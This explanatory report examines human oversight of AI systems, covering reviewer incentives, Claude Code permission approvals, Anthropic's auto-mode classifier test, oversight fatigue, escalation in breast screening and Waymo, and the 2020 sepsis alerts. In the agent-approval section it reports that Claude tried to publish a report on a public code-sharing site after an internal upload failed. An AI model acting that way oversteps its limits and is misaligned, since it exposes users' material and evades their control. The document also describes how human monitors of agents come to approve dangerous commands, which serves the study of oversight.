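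An intervention can come too late to work, which is easy to overlook. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish three ways of overseeing AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps): auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. An audit is enough for a wrong ledger entry, which someone can still change next week, but it comes too late for a confidential email that has already gone to a customer.

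### Correcting, reporting and halting

A reviewer who finds an error can correct that output, report a pattern of similar errors, or halt the system.

| Action | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct one output** | The receipt in question | The model will probably make the same mistake on the next similar receipt |
| **Report a pattern** | Nothing at once, but it gives others grounds to retrain or restrict the model | Errors continue until somebody acts on the report |
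| **Halt the system** | Every output, right or wrong | People must do the work, or it waits |

People who correct errors one at a time can miss a pattern. If ten bookkeepers each fix two misread receipts from the same country in a week, none of them has much reason for alarm, but the office has 20 errors with a common cause. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system. The bookkeepers' corrections help with systemic oversight only if the software records them and someone reads the record.

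A halt can be partial. The office could stop using the model on foreign receipts and keep using it on domestic invoices, which avoids most of the cost of a full halt. The American hospital that switched off its sepsis alert during the pandemic could not do this, because a fever no longer indicated the same thing in any of its patients.

### An experiment on willingness

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers will overrule a wrong mark when nothing prevents them. In the study, 1,339 Greek teachers were asked to review a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. Each was randomly told that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark.

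The experiment also randomly varied the direction of the error. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers had a list of which answers were right and could enter any mark they liked. They therefore had the authority, control and information to correct the error, so the experiment mainly tested whether they were willing to.

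The researchers measured the distance between each teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points. In the harsh version, teachers were off by about 1.4 points on average when they thought a colleague had given the mark, and 1.6 when they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (plausible range 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average distance when the mark was attributed to a colleague. Without adjustment, the difference was about 14%.

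Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes this as a lower likelihood of correction, but its main result is an average distance, which does not show how many teachers corrected the mark. Most of the gap appeared whether the wrong mark was labelled as a colleague's or as AI's. Teachers were reluctant to move far from a colleague's wrong mark, and somewhat more reluctant when the mark was labelled as AI's.

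In the lenient version, the AI label made no statistically significant difference. This estimate was much less precise, with a plausible range from −0.63 to 0.41, so the effect could still be as large as the one on harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because teachers rated the grader only after they had given their own mark. They also rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions, which doesn't fit the explanation well. The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. But the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain, so they are not a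 sound basis for a school to choose its reviewers.

The experiment was an online survey and did not affect any real student's mark. Real marking is also more ambiguous, and teachers may be more or less willing to overrule an AI when they are unsure of the right answer. If the result applies to other work, organisations should check most carefully the outputs that seem strict, such as a rejected insurance claim, because reviewers may be least likely to correct those.

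### Penalties and rewards for overriding

The teachers risked nothing by changing a mark, but an employee may risk more by objecting, which changes how sure they need to be before they do.

Suppose a needless override causes a reviewer four times as much trouble as accepting a wrong output. If p is the chance that the output is wrong, overriding is in the reviewer's interest only when p > 4(1 − p), or p > 80%. In the earlier example, where a missed error cost the firm 15 times as much as a needless challenge, the firm wanted reviewers to object whenever p exceeded about 6%. Between 6% and 80%, a reviewer who wants to stay out of trouble will accept outputs that the firm wants challenged.

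A subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to predict how long each patient would need to stay in a nursing home, according to Ross and Herman's 2023 investigation for the news site STAT, *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*. Managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. The company replied that the tool was a guide and did not decide coverage. Under such a target, even a correct override counts against the employee, so a patient unlike those in the training data gets little benefit from having a human reviewer.

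Workers successfully challenge algorithms in some settings. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call. A technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong scores. Staff, who also had their own information, including what the caller had told them, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. This was true even where an override needed a supervisor's approval, though that requirement may have discouraged some staff from objecting.

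*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that reviewers have the expertise to judge the output, that they not benefit from approving it, and that employers drop volume targets that punish careful checking. An accounts office that pays a bonus for invoices processed per hour would go against the last two recommendations, because staff would earn more by approving invoices quickly than by checking them carefully.

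They also suggest tracking how often reviewers disagree with an AI, since a falling rate may mean that people have stopped checking. As they acknowledge, this is workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the same figures in a performance review. The figures are also ambiguous, because disagreement should fall when the model improves. An employer would learn more by checking a sample of overrides and acceptances to see which were right.

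### How people approve an agent's actions

With AI agents, people often have to judge an action before it happens. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code works on a programmer's computer, where it can edit files, run commands and fetch material from outside. Under manual review, a permission request works roughly as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action, such as deleting a folder.
2. The program that runs the agent compares the action with the user's standing rules, which allow some actions and forbid others.
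3. If no rule settles the matter, the program pauses and shows the user the command.
4. The user approves it once, approves it and asks not to see such requests again, or rejects it.

The user therefore has the authority and a control that works in time. But a rejection may stop only one command. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after the report failed to upload to an internal drive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that users be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

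Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were describing their own diligence. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything.

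About three-quarters of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it depends on people recognising which requests are dangerous.

Careful reading also brings little visible reward. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user takes ten seconds to read each request, and reading catches every dangerous one. The user then spends almost three hours reading for each dangerous command they stop, and the other 999 commands would have been harmless even if nobody had read them.

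### Anthropic's test of manual approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. In a controlled test, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

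Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 it let through. In this test, adding a person behind the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

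The company ran this comparison to support a change to its own product, and the conditions may have made people look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. The comparison also reports only hit rates, not the share of safe commands that the classifier blocks. But a hit rate of 13.6% is so low that programmers with more at stake could triple it and still miss most of the dangerous commands.

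Users are much more willing to object to plans. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people engage more with one large decision than with dozens of small ones.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, beyond causing boredom, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, commands and explanations than its user can follow, and the user starts to approve requests without close attention. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice at the task and loses track of what is happening. The user is then least able to step in when something rare goes wrong, which is when competent oversight matters most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in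 1983.

Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals of user approval, which could create a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, a developer who treats those approvals as successes may train the next model to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, and users would then be even less likely to review carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. A search engine gives its user a document to evaluate, they reply, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that a tired person may not read them, and that no interface can fix an unsuitable reviewer or a shift that is too long. They also argue that organisations have to oversee the agents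 they use today, whereas the claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary relies on future advances.

Anthropic's test supports the claim that attention falls within a session, but it cannot show that people lose skill over months. The colonoscopy study offers suggestive evidence of that loss, though from another field. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

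Proposed remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI and planted errors. Another proposal is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the user all its changes together. This would reduce interruptions, but it is safe only if the user can still undo the changes.

### Amazon's case against approving every step

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, made a similar criticism in an interview with *The Register*, quoted in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026). He said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions will do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff, who run to every alarm when they are new but become less disciplined after enough false alarms.

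Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named employee. That employee answers for the result, even if nobody approved the individual steps. Narrow permissions, automatic safeguards and a complete record of actions replace a human reviewer at the end of the process.

Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer this, because customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each step. Amazon's technical guidance is less sweeping. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from its cloud-computing business, AWS, warns that reviewing every action produces "rubber-stamp approvals" and that reviewing none gives the agent unlimited freedom. It advises pausing the agent only for high-risk operations and giving the reviewer enough context to decide.

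*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It would let organisations relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. This is reasonable for familiar work, but an agent's good record on domestic invoices is weak evidence that it will handle foreign ones well. Organisations should therefore relax approval requirements only for particular kinds of task, and restore them when the cases change.

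Tiered approval also depends on somebody sorting the actions correctly in advance. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Users blocked fewer actions that exceeded the agent's remit when they wrote policies beforehand than when they decided on each action as it came up. Many participants had set their rules to "ask" and then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Fewer requests will therefore help only if people consider the remaining ones carefully.

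### The attention that agents demand

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six times as many hours as employees. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as monitoring the agents and building tools to see what they are doing.

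The half-week is an estimate of how long reading in full would take, and employees may not spend that long on it. Anthropic is also an extreme case, since it makes the agents and has organised its work around them.

The study treats human attention as the bottleneck on what agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that the study does not discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. The waiting may be a good sign for oversight, because if the company reduced it by having people approve faster, it would get more output but less checking.

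### Blame for errors reviewers could not catch

When an error gets through, the person who approved it is easy to identify. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that this person often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator can absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

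One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. They had made some, but they had also relied on a misleading display.

The writer Cory Doctorow makes a related complaint about office work. *Your Boss Loves AI* (Torres, 2026) summarises his distinction between a "centaur", a person who uses AI to extend their own work, and a "reverse centaur", in which the AI does the work and the person is there to catch its mistakes. Doctorow argues that checkers are held responsible for errors they were not equipped to prevent, because they cannot fully verify the output without redoing it. This is too general, since some outputs are quick to check, but it fairly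 describes jobs where checking does require redoing the work, especially when the employer sets the pace.

Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Managers may then deploy a system they would otherwise have considered too risky, because they believe someone is catching its errors.

The usual reply is that an organisation can match responsibility to the power to intervene. A reviewer would answer for an error only if they had a sign of it they could reasonably have noticed, time to act, and the authority and controls to change the result. If the software hid the receipt needed to spot the error, the people who designed or bought the software would be responsible. If a manager set a quota of 300 invoices a day when a careful reviewer can check 120, the manager would be responsible for the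 resulting errors.

Comparing reviewers' performance can help identify why an error was missed. After 50 requests, about 95% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Dismissing one of them for doing this at work would have achieved little, because nearly anyone in the same position would have done the same. But if 95% of reviewers catch a type of error and one person repeatedly misses it, that person's training or effort is a more likely cause.

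Brandwine holds the person who set the agent to work accountable. That person can choose the task and may be able to limit the permissions, so they often have more control than a reviewer who sees one command at a time. Holding the user accountable is less fair when their manager requires them to use the agent and their IT department sets its permissions. With their name in the log, that employee would also become a crumple zone, taking the blame for actions they had little control over.

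Removing responsibility from reviewers altogether would also be a mistake. In the grading experiment, Goulas and colleagues link part of the AI label's effect to teachers' views of the grader's responsibility. They suggest that teachers let harsh marks stand when they saw the AI as accountable. This evidence is only suggestive, for the same reasons as their findings on competence. But someone who believes a wrong mark is the machine's responsibility has less reason to correct it, even with the right answers in front of them.

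## Who decides the edge cases

A bookkeeper may doubt that a model was right to file a foreign receipt under travel but not know which account is correct, and the firm's written rules may not mention such receipts. This is an edge case, meaning that the model, the rules and the front-line reviewer can't settle it reliably. The bookkeeper needs to escalate it to someone with more authority or expertise. If nobody has agreed in advance who that is, the bookkeeper has to guess or leave the receipt unresolved.

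### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight covers single outputs. Systemic oversight covers results over time and can lead to changes in the model, staff training and working methods. In the compliance layer, people check the whole arrangement against laws and contracts and can order the organisation to correct it.

People in every layer follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. For example, a radiologist at a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding on head scans sees that it has marked a bleed where there is none. The radiologist judges that the error could lead to harmful treatment, decides to override it and rewrites the report. A safety officer follows the loop with a month of results and might find that the false marks cluster in patients who have had brain surgery. The radiology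 committee can then stop using the AI for those patients and report the fault to the vendor. Monitoring continues in both layers to check whether the change worked.

The people at each layer have information that the others lack. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, an AI scores recorded job interviews, and its transcripts are worse when the sound is poor and English is not the applicant's first language. A hiring manager can notice one garbled transcript and ignore the score. Only a technician who compares scores across groups can see that the system underrates many such applicants, and the technician can switch the system off. A compliance officer then judges whether this is a fairness problem.

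The layers also work at different speeds. A person with diabetes may check their automated insulin pump several times an hour, while their clinic reviews the records about once a quarter. A fault that the patient can't recognise could last for months unless an incident prompts an earlier review.

### What each role sees and may decide

The table adapts Gaube and colleagues' examples from radiology and air traffic control to six roles.

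| Role | What they see | What they may decide | To whom they escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Front-line reviewer** | One case, with the AI's output and the evidence behind it | Whether to accept, correct or ignore the output | The supervisor |
| **Supervisor or senior expert** | Difficult cases from many reviewers | The single case, the guidance for similar ones, and a temporary stop on one kind of case | The technical monitor for a suspected fault, the committee for a lasting restriction |
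| **Technical monitor** | Totals and trends, such as alert rates, overrides and processing times | Whether a change looks like a fault, and an emergency stop | The committee and the vendor |
| **Governance committee** | Reports from all of the above, and the effects on the service | Whether to restrict, suspend or resume use | The vendor for repairs, the compliance officer for possible breaches |
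| **Compliance officer** | Audits, incident reports and complaints | Whether the organisation meets its obligations, and what it must correct | Senior management and the regulator |
| **Vendor** | Fault reports and logs that customers share | Changes to the model and its software | The regulator and other affected customers |

One person can hold several roles. In a small accounts office, the senior bookkeeper may be both supervisor and technical monitor. The compliance role most needs to be separate, as it is in Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, because otherwise people audit their own decisions.

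A hospital can switch off a model it has bought but usually depends on the vendor to repair it. The vendor may be the only party able to notice the same fault at several hospitals, but it also has a commercial reason to keep the model running. A contract should therefore state how quickly the vendor must answer a fault report and whether it must warn other customers.

### How a supervisor settles an edge case

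Suppose a contractor abroad sends a handwritten receipt that covers a hotel room and equipment hire. The model has put the whole amount under travel, and the firm has no rule for mixed receipts. The supervisor handles the receipt in four steps.

1. **Decide the case.** The supervisor studies the receipt and the contract before looking at the model's answer, to avoid anchoring on it, and splits the amount between two accounts.
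2. **Record the reason.** "Split because the contract lists equipment separately" helps the next person. "Model wrong" does not.
3. **Generalise from repeated decisions.** After several similar receipts, the supervisor writes a rule for mixed receipts, and the developers can add the decided cases to the next round of training.
4. **Restrict use when cases multiply.** If mixed receipts start to arrive every day, the supervisor sends all handwritten foreign receipts straight to people until the developers have fixed the model.

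The third step can spread a mistake, because a wrong rule affects every receipt it covers, while a wrong decision affects only one. A second expert should approve each new rule, and the rule should have a review date, since a change in tax law could make it wrong.

For the fourth step, the office needs to know how many cases in a day should trigger an investigation. If edge cases of one kind arrive independently at an average of two a day, the daily number follows a Poisson distribution. Eight or more would arrive on only about one day in 900, so eight is strong evidence that something has changed. A trigger of six would give an earlier warning, but it would also go off by chance about four times in a year of 250 working days. If a false alarm takes only an hour to investigate, the lower trigger is probably better.

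A count of escalated cases misses errors that nobody suspects. A foreign receipt misread with a confidence score of 0.95 never reaches the supervisor, so a week with few escalations may mean that the model is doing well or that its errors look convincing. The supervisor should also check a random sample of outputs that nobody escalated.

### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening in the United Kingdom had a procedure for edge cases before AI. Two specialists read each mammogram and say whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a further review called arbitration settles the case. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to arbitration when an AI replaces the second specialist.

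The researchers used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, most with several years of follow-up. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases by each centre's normal rules. One centre sent a case to arbitration only if the first two readers disagreed. The other sent one whenever either reader wanted to recall the woman, even if both agreed.

| | Centre that arbitrates disagreements | Centre that arbitrates all proposed recalls |
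|---|---|---|
| **Arbitrations with two human readers** | 891 | 2,558 |
| **Arbitrations with one human reader and the AI** | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| **Change in arbitrations** | +142% | +22% |
| **Estimated change in total reading time** | −36% | −44% |

The same AI more than doubled arbitration at one centre and raised it by about a fifth at the other, so an organisation cannot predict its escalations from the model alone. Total reading time fell at both centres, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. But the AI may not save time for the people who arbitrate, so a centre could end up with spare readers and too few arbiters.

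The real increase may also differ from these figures, because the first readers made their decisions years earlier, without working alongside an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that studies of past data can underestimate the arbitration burden, which depends on how often people and the AI disagree.

The AI did not read 8.7% of the cases, including those of women with breast implants, and a working service would need two people to read them. This simple kind of deferral doesn't rely on the model's confidence, but it works only for limits that somebody knows in advance.

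After arbitration, the AI and one human reader did about as well as two human readers. But the arbiters had removed most of the AI's main advantage, which was in flagging cancers that later appeared between screenings. Before arbitration, the AI or its human partner recommended recall in 32% of these cases, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%.

The arbiters overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer or developed it within the follow-up period. They also correctly overruled it for 2,307 women without cancer, or about 25 right decisions for each wrong one. Overruling the AI was much better for these women overall if both kinds of error count equally, but worse if missing an early cancer is more than 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. This comparison favors the AI, because a recall might not have found every cancer. In 36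 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had not marked it correctly.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested a different arrangement on 10,889 women attending routine screening in Scotland. Two people read every mammogram as usual, and arbiters saw the AI's opinion only when the AI recommended a recall that the normal process had rejected. This led to 1,345 extra reviews and 55 extra recalls, which found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found.

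About 90% of the extra reviews took a minute or less. The arbiters also recorded why they rejected the AI's recommendations. In 54% of rejected cases, they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms, and in 30% the marked area had benign features. Developers can use records like these to learn what a model lacks. Warren and colleagues, whose arbiters also relied on earlier mammograms, suggest that future models should take them into account.

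The Scottish study also shows why someone has to monitor the technology itself. An old coding error ended computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women never reached the AI. The readers could not have noticed this from individual cases, because a missing warning looks the same as a clean result. Someone monitoring the system could find the error by comparing the number of images taken with the number the AI received.

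### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless car companies have to handle edge cases within seconds. When a car run by the American company Waymo meets an ambiguous situation, its software can send a request to a remote worker, who looks at the scene and offers information or suggests a path. The software then decides whether to follow the advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

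| | Breast screening in London | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| **What starts an escalation** | Two readers disagree, or either wants a recall | The car's software sends a request |
| **Who has the final say** | The human arbiters | The car's software |
| **If nobody is free** | The mammogram waits | The car decides without advice or pulls over |

The software makes the final decision because the car's sensors have more recent information than the remote worker. A cyclist may move into the suggested path before the worker's advice arrives. An arbiter reading a mammogram doesn't have this disadvantage, because the image doesn't change.

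In early 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they run this work. The replies from Aurora (2026), Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and others describe several levels of authority. Waymo sends each request to a worker certified for that kind of task. Its most experienced staff, the Event Response Team, handle collisions, the police and towing. Supervisors support the workers during shifts, and team leads review samples of their decisions. A worker who makes a mistake loses their certification until they retrain.

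Companies set different limits on what staff may do. Aurora's staff can only advise its trucks, while Tesla's can take direct control of a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Senator Markey's office (2026) called the result a patchwork of safety practices and criticised the companies' lack of openness. Waymo, for example, treated the frequency of requests as a trade secret, so outsiders can't judge whether 70 workers are enough.

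On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that cars froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo eventually suspended the service in the area.

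The cars had instructions for dark traffic lights, so the situation was not entirely new. The failure came from a cautious escalation rule that had worked in smaller outages. Stopping to ask a human is usually safe for one car, but hundreds of waiting cars can block streets that ambulances need. Waymo has since given its software more information about power cuts so that cars can proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks, so the company needs evidence that the cars handle those junctions well without those checks.

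### How many people escalation takes

The number of people needed depends on how many cases arrive, how often staff escalate them and how long each escalated case takes. For example, an organisation might process 10,000 cases a day and spend six minutes on each escalated case.

| Share escalated | Cases a day | Hours of work | People needed at eight hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8%** | 800 | 80 | 10 |
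| **24%** | 2,400 | 240 | 30 |

If the share rises to 24% and the organisation still has ten people, they can settle 800 cases each day and must leave 1,600. After five days, 8,000 cases are waiting, which would take the team ten days to clear even if no new ones arrived. They could keep up only by spending two minutes on each case instead of six. People need breaks, so the figures in the table are too low for a real office.

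Delays begin before a team runs out of hours. If cases reach a single supervisor at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision as

T = s / (1 − u)

where s is the average time per case and u is the share of the supervisor's time that casework fills. With six minutes per case, a supervisor who is busy 80% of the time takes an average of 30 minutes to return a decision. At 95%, the average is two hours. Larger teams have shorter queues at the same workload, but they too need spare time if decisions are urgent.

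Organisations are also tempted to escalate fewer cases when a queue builds up. But if a sudden change in the cases caused the queue, the model's answers are more likely to be wrong, so raising the threshold for escalation removes human checks when the organisation most needs them.

The safer response is often to reduce the number of cases that enter the system. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer cars available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. Aurora designs its trucks to pull over safely if nobody answers a request. An accounts office could delay payments that are not yet due. It is better to plan such measures before a crisis, because a supervisor with 1,600 cases waiting has little time to do so.

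### The sepsis alerts of 2020

Hospitals faced a sudden rise in AI alerts at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Many American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital issued an alert at a score of 6.

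*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts that threshold would produce at hospitals in four health systems, allowing at most one per patient per day. The study lined up the hospitals' records by the week of the first Covid-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
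| **Three weeks before the first case** | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| **Week of the first case** | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| **One week after** | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| **Two weeks after** | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| **Three weeks after** | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| **Five weeks after** | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. At the earlier rate per patient, the remaining patients would have produced about 622 alerts a day, less than half the actual number. One week after the first case, the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise, but the total number of alerts was still slightly below normal. A monitor should therefore track alerts per patient as well as the total.

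In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the university hospital's committee on clinical AI, recalls that nurses reported levels of alerts that "felt untenable". If their patients were typical of the 24 hospitals, a nurse with ten patients would have gone from about one alert a day to two. The committee switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital's first Covid-19 patient.

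Nurses could see how much the alerts disrupted their work and whether a patient seemed to have sepsis. They could not easily tell whether the model had become less accurate, because most sepsis alerts are false even in ordinary times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports six false alerts for every true one at the threshold its researchers chose. At that rate, a nurse who received 20 alerts would expect about three to be true, but about a fifth of the time only one or none would be, just by chance.

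The committee could combine reports from many wards, compare alerts with patient numbers and ask what else had changed. It also had the authority to stop the alerts for everyone. It did not have the comparison of 24 hospitals, which was not published until November 2021. It could not have known within a few weeks how many alerts were correct.

It is still unclear whether the model was failing. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and attribute them to dataset shift. Wong and colleagues are more cautious, although Singh co-wrote both papers. They did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct.

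The decision to switch off the alerts was still reasonable. Even a correct alert is of little use if nobody has time to respond, and many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit Covid-19. Wong and colleagues also note that nobody had shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes, so the hospital probably lost little by switching the alerts off. A committee could instead have raised the alert threshold, which would have reduced the workload but missed more patients with sepsis. That might be the better choice for a system with a proven benefit.

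The case depended on nurses' complaints reaching people who could act on them. Finlayson and colleagues advise committees to make reporting easy, acknowledge each clinician's concern and explain what they did about it. They also suggest running a model silently when a hospital introduces it in a new setting, so the committee can check its outputs before clinicians see them. A hospital could do the same before switching a suspended model back on.

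### When each person leaves it to someone else

Adding people to an oversight system can make each of them less likely to act, because everyone assumes someone else will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they wrote out the roles in their hiring example, where two people both had formal oversight duties. They also warn of unclear responsibilities between air traffic controllers and supervisors.

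Reviewers who rely on each other can cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 70% of errors. Two such reviewers whose misses are independent would together miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But if each relies on the other and catches only 45%, together they would miss about 30% (0.55 × 0.55), roughly the same as one reviewer working alone.

Assigning each case to one person reduces the risk. Tesla's remote workers, for example, can connect to a car only when software assigns it to them. An accounts office could handle escalations the same way. The bookkeeper would remain responsible for a receipt until a named supervisor accepted it, and the software would alert a deputy if the supervisor hadn't done so within an hour.

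Responsibility for a pattern is harder to assign than responsibility for a single case, because a pattern appears only across several cases. Supervisors may assume that the technical monitor has noticed a trend, while the monitor assumes that a supervisor would report anything serious, so the system may stay in use without anyone having decided that it should. One person should therefore be required to review the combined record on a fixed day and state in writing whether use of the system may continue.

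Outsourcing adds another gap in oversight. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, where contractors oversee them under Waymo's supervision. This doesn't necessarily make their advice worse, but the contractors may see the workers' mistakes while Waymo sees how the cars behave. A fault that involves both will be hard to find unless Waymo and the contractors combine their records.

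### Where future supervisors will come from

Supervisors usually learn to judge edge cases by first handling many ordinary ones. The Scottish arbiters rejected more than half of the AI's extra recommendations because comparison with a woman's earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and specialists need to have seen many normal mammograms to judge that. If AI takes over the routine cases, trainees lose much of this practice and may never gain the skill, while experienced staff may lose it through disuse.

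Driverless-car companies can still hire people who gained their driving experience elsewhere. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who held commercial driving licences, as remote staff. Tesla tries to recruit people who have worked in ride-hailing or other driving jobs. If driverless vehicles replace many of those jobs, this supply will shrink, although most people may continue to drive their own cars. Radiology can't recruit from outside in this way, because people read mammograms only as part of their work.

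Screening services may struggle to protect training. Warren and colleagues report that the United Kingdom has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and that the shortfall could reach 40% by 2028. The shortage is a reason to let AI replace the second reader, but this halves the number of human readings of the mammograms the AI can process. A service that uses all the saved time to clear its backlog may have fewer experienced arbiters in ten years, when it will probably have more disagreements for them to resolve.

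Simulation can replace some of the lost practice. Waymo trains its remote staff on recordings of real events, and a screening service could build a similar collection of difficult mammograms with known outcomes. This would let a trainee see rare cases in a month that a specialist might otherwise see over several years. But a trainee who sees only rare cases may come to expect them too often, so the collection must also include plenty of normal ones.

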